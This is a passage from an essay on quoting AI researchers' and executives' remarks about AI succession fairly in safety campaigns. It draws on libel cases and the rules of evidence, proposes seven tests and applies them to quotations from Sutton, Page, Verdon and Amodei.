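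In *Price v. Stossel* (Schroeder, 2010), a federal appeals court later applied this test to a genuine recording. ABC had broadcast a clip of the television preacher Frederick Price saying that he had a 25-room mansion, a $6 million yacht and a helicopter. In the full sermon, he was speaking as an imaginary rich man whose life was spiritually empty. The trial judge dismissed Price's libel claim because he really was very rich. The appeals court reversed that decision, holding that the judge should have compared the clip with what Price said in the sermon, not with what he owned.

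The same reasoning rules out a common excuse for clipped quotations, that the speaker holds the view anyway. If someone joins fragments of Sutton's 2015 talk, the result has to match what he meant in that talk, even if other evidence shows that he accepts human extinction.

But a campaigner can stay within libel law and still quote very unfairly. To win damages, an American public figure has to prove that the writer knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, a second jury found some of Malcolm's quotations false and one of them defamatory, but did not find the recklessness that libel requires. Schroeder decided only that the preacher might be able to prove the clip false, not that ABC was liable. Libel law also offers almost no protection against nutpicking, because it generally protects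 identifiable people, and the thousands of engineers whom a leaflet lumps together with Sutton would have little chance of suing.

### How courts treat secondhand and partial statements

The American rules of evidence don't govern campaigns, but the committee that drafted them had to decide how far a court should trust a report of what somebody said. The United States Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013) includes the committee's explanations. (The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) has since amended Rule 801, which defines hearsay, with effect from 1 December 2026. The analogy depends on the committee's reasons, not on the exact wording.)

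A witness can perceive an event wrongly, forget it or describe it badly. Courts try to expose such errors by putting witnesses under oath, watching them testify and letting the other side cross-examine them. Hearsay is a statement made outside the hearing and offered to prove that it is true. Courts distrust it because the speaker made it without these safeguards. If Tristan Harris testified about interviews his friend conducted with AI executives, lawyers could question Harris but not the friend.

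The committee acknowledged that some hearsay, despite lacking these safeguards, is better than much of the evidence that has them, and that it would be "clear folly" always to prefer no evidence to imperfect evidence. Campaigners can likewise use secondhand reports, as long as they tell readers the reports are secondhand.

A statement isn't hearsay if it matters only that somebody made it. Elon Musk told the jury about his quarrel with Page to explain why OpenAI exists, and for that purpose only what Musk heard and how he reacted mattered. Campaigners who repeat the story usually want to prove what Page believed, so they need better evidence.

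Courts allow one side to use the other side's words against it. The committee justified this by the adversary system, in which the person quoted is present and can deny or explain the statement, and not by any claim that such words are especially reliable. Sutton can do much the same when a campaigner quotes his published talks.

The rule also covers statements that a party's employees made while employed, on subjects within the scope of their work. This is a useful guide to when a remark should count against a company. The slide attributed to Jared Kaplan about a "vision for a better world" comes close to meeting this test, since a founder's job plausibly includes setting out such a vision. A researcher who says over drinks that he is okay with human extinction is probably not speaking within the scope of his job.

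Courts accept a statement against interest for a different reason. *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, lets a court hear such a statement from someone who is unavailable to testify. The statement must have been so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true. In *Masson*, the U.S. Supreme Court used the same idea to explain why self-condemning quotations are so persuasive. We assume nobody would admit to arrogance or dishonesty without good reason.

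Remarks about AI succession are persuasive largely because they seem to be against the speaker's interest, but often they aren't. A remark is against the speaker's interest only if he expects it to harm him. Sutton is proud of his view, and Daniel Faggella organises events to promote his own. The researcher who spoke to a Vox reporter over drinks probably expected to remain anonymous. A better reason to believe Sutton is sincere is that he has argued for similar views for more than ten years.

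Courts also have a rule about missing context. When one side introduces a statement, the other can require the court to hear any other part of it, or any other statement, "that in fairness ought to be considered at the same time" (U.S. Supreme Court, *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, 2023, in force since 1 December 2023). The committee that proposed the amendments noted that some courts already stopped a party who had misled with part of a statement from objecting to the rest (reprinted in Colorado Judicial Branch, 2025).

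The rule requires only the context needed for fairness, but requires it immediately. No opposing lawyer can insist on the missing words in a campaign leaflet, so the campaigner has to supply them. Publishing them a week later may not help, since nobody has tested how far the full context would undo the impression one of these clips leaves.

### Seven tests

These rules suggest seven questions to ask before using a succession remark:

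1. Can readers find the speaker's own words or, failing that, learn who reported them?
2. Would the surrounding words, or another statement by the same person, change the meaning?
3. Was the speaker serious, and how do we know?
4. Does the speaker still hold the view?
5. What is the speaker's role, and does it give them power over AI?
6. Is there evidence of how many other people hold the view?
7. Does the campaigner's conclusion claim more than the quotation shows?

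The question about tone follows from *Masson*, because the Court counted the manner of a statement as part of its meaning. The question about numbers follows from the Charity Commission's demand for an evidence base. A quotation does not need a good answer to every question. For example, the question about numbers matters only when the quotation supports a claim about how common a view is.

The table shows how the tests apply to four remarks. Sutton was answering a question about AIs wiping out humanity. Page's words come from Musk's testimony. Guillaume Verdon was confirming that the consciousness his movement, e/acc, hopes to preserve does not have to be human. Dario Amodei was discussing situations where lives are at stake.

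| Test | Sutton: "I think it would be OK" | Page: "that would be fine" | Verdon: "Yes. Correct" | Amodei: "we really want to turn it over" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original source | *Wall Street Journal* interview, 2025 | No record; Musk's testimony in 2026 | Post on X, December 2022 | Recorded *New York Times* interview, February 2026 |
| Full context | Only if humans are holding the universe back; elsewhere he wants change to be voluntary | Uncertain; Tegmark's account has no such line | Meaningless without the question he was answering | Unclear whether "it" means decisions in general or tasks such as driving |
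| Tone | Serious | Unknown | Comic pseudonym, but his written principles agree | Serious |
| Present view | Still urged people to embrace AI in February 2026 | Unknown | No known retraction | Called government by AI "a terrible idea" in November 2026 |
| Role | Eminent researcher and start-up founder | Board member with a large share of the votes at Alphabet | Leader of e/acc and head of a start-up | Chief executive of Anthropic |
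| How many agree | No count | No count | No count; he speaks of "parts of e/acc" | No count; Axios's sources said "some employees" |
| Fair conclusion | One eminent researcher would accept extinction on a condition | Musk says that Page would accept extinction | The leader of e/acc would accept non-human successors | Amodei wants AI to take over something in life-critical cases |

Campaigners can use Sutton's and Verdon's remarks if they include the condition and the question. They can use Page's remark only as Musk's allegation, and they can't use Amodei's until they know what "it" referred to. Sutton's and Verdon's remarks do best on these tests, but those two men have the least power over the leading companies, so quoting them does little to support a claim about influence.

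### An overstated sentence, rewritten

Imagine a leaflet that says: "The people building AI say it would be fine if it wiped us all out." The sentence attributes one alleged remark by Page to a whole profession. It names neither him nor Musk, and "say" suggests that AI builders are repeating this openly today. A version that passes the tests would read:

> Richard Sutton, who shared computer science's highest award for work that leading AI companies use, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that it would be "OK" for AI to wipe us out if humans were holding the universe back. He has also said he wants any change to be voluntary. We don't know how many AI researchers agree with him. The heads of the companies racing to build superintelligence should tell the public whether they agree with him.

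This is about five times as long and no longer accuses a whole profession. But it names a real person whose words readers can check, and it ends with a demand that executives will find awkward to refuse.

A placard needs something shorter, such as "AI pioneer Richard Sutton says AI wiping us out could be 'OK'. Do AI's bosses agree?" Readers can infer from "could" that there is a condition, but not what it is, so the placard should link to the interview. The question could still make readers suspicious of the bosses, so it is fair only if the campaigners want an answer and would publish one that did not suit them.

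### Opponents who ignore the rules

Some advocates will object that these tests hold them back while their opponents say whatever they like, and they have reason to worry. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a pro-AI political network backed by venture capitalists and AI executives claims to have raised $140 million. Johnston, who is sympathetic to safety advocates, reports that critics have tried to equate support for regulation with extremism, and thinks this is working in many ways.

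Overstatement may also spread better than careful wording. Jacob Coxon made a sweeping claim about what "the people building AI" believe, and his posts announcing his resignation from Anthropic had 173 million views by the time Johnston wrote.

But the tests are less restrictive than this objection suggests, because they let campaigners be angry and argue for only one side. The Charity Commission accepted that emotive advertising was legitimate when an animal welfare charity campaigned for a ban on hunting with dogs. A campaigner who quotes Sutton accurately can also call his view monstrous.

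Safety advocates also have more to lose from a bad quotation than companies do. They are asking legislators to act against a disaster that hasn't happened, so they depend heavily on people trusting their judgement. Transformer reports that the commentator Anton Leicht sees expert credibility as one of the movement's best assets and worries that a badly run popular campaign could ruin it. A company that wants legislators to do nothing only has to make them doubt the warnings, and a misquotation by advocates helps it do that.

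An advocate who thinks everyone may soon die could decide that a misleading leaflet is worth the risk. But people who learned that he reasoned this way would have reason to doubt his other claims, including his warning about the danger.

### Shielding the powerful

Under these tests, campaigners need a survey only when they say that other people agree with the person they quote. If a chief executive said on the record that he would welcome our replacement, it would be absurd to make them survey 1,000 engineers before quoting him. This answers another objection, that a powerful person could use the demand for a representative sample to deflect criticism of his own statements.

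Journalistic and legal standards also allow scrutiny of powerful people. The Society of Professional Journalists tells reporters to be "vigilant and courageous" about holding the powerful accountable, and American libel law deliberately makes it hard for public figures to sue. But a secondhand remark like Page's does not become more reliable because the person quoted is powerful.

Powerful people could abuse two of the tests. A speaker might claim that every embarrassing quotation is out of context. He should then have to point to the missing words and explain how they change the meaning, as Price the preacher could. A speaker might also disown a remark as soon as it causes trouble. The campaigner should report that, but doesn't have to drop the quotation. Readers can decide whether the speaker changed his mind or only his public position.

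### When safety advocates are the ones quoted

People who quote safety advocates should have to pass the same tests. John Sherman said on a podcast that the right response to the AI race was to go to AI laboratories around the country and "burn them down". Transformer reports that clips of this surfaced soon after the Center for AI Safety hired him as director of public engagement, and that the organisation parted ways with him little more than two weeks after the hire. The center said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted his language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to "shut it down" once they learned that AI was putting their lives at risk.

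The clip is fair evidence that a prominent safety advocate has talked about burning down laboratories, because it records his own words. His role makes them more important, since the organisation had hired him to speak to the public. A fair account would include his clarification and his regret. It would also say when he made the remark, because a statement from before he was hired is weaker evidence about his employer.

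The clip doesn't show that safety advocates want violence. The centre removed him quickly, which suggests that his words did not represent its policy, though some staff may have agreed with him. A critic who wrote "AI safety groups want to burn down the labs" would misrepresent safety advocates in the same way that the imaginary leaflet misrepresents AI builders.

A critic would need even more care in citing the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at it. According to Transformer, the man arrested for the attack had reportedly posted 34 messages over a couple of years on Discord, in PauseAI's public chat forum. Posting on a public forum doesn't make someone a spokesman for the group that runs it. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence".

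A critic could still argue that constant warnings of extinction might drive someone to violence, even if everyone who issues them abhors it. Evidence for that would have to come from what listeners do, not from advocates' most extreme remarks. Transformer points out that climate campaigners have told the public for decades that the stakes are existential, and have caused less violence than one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people.
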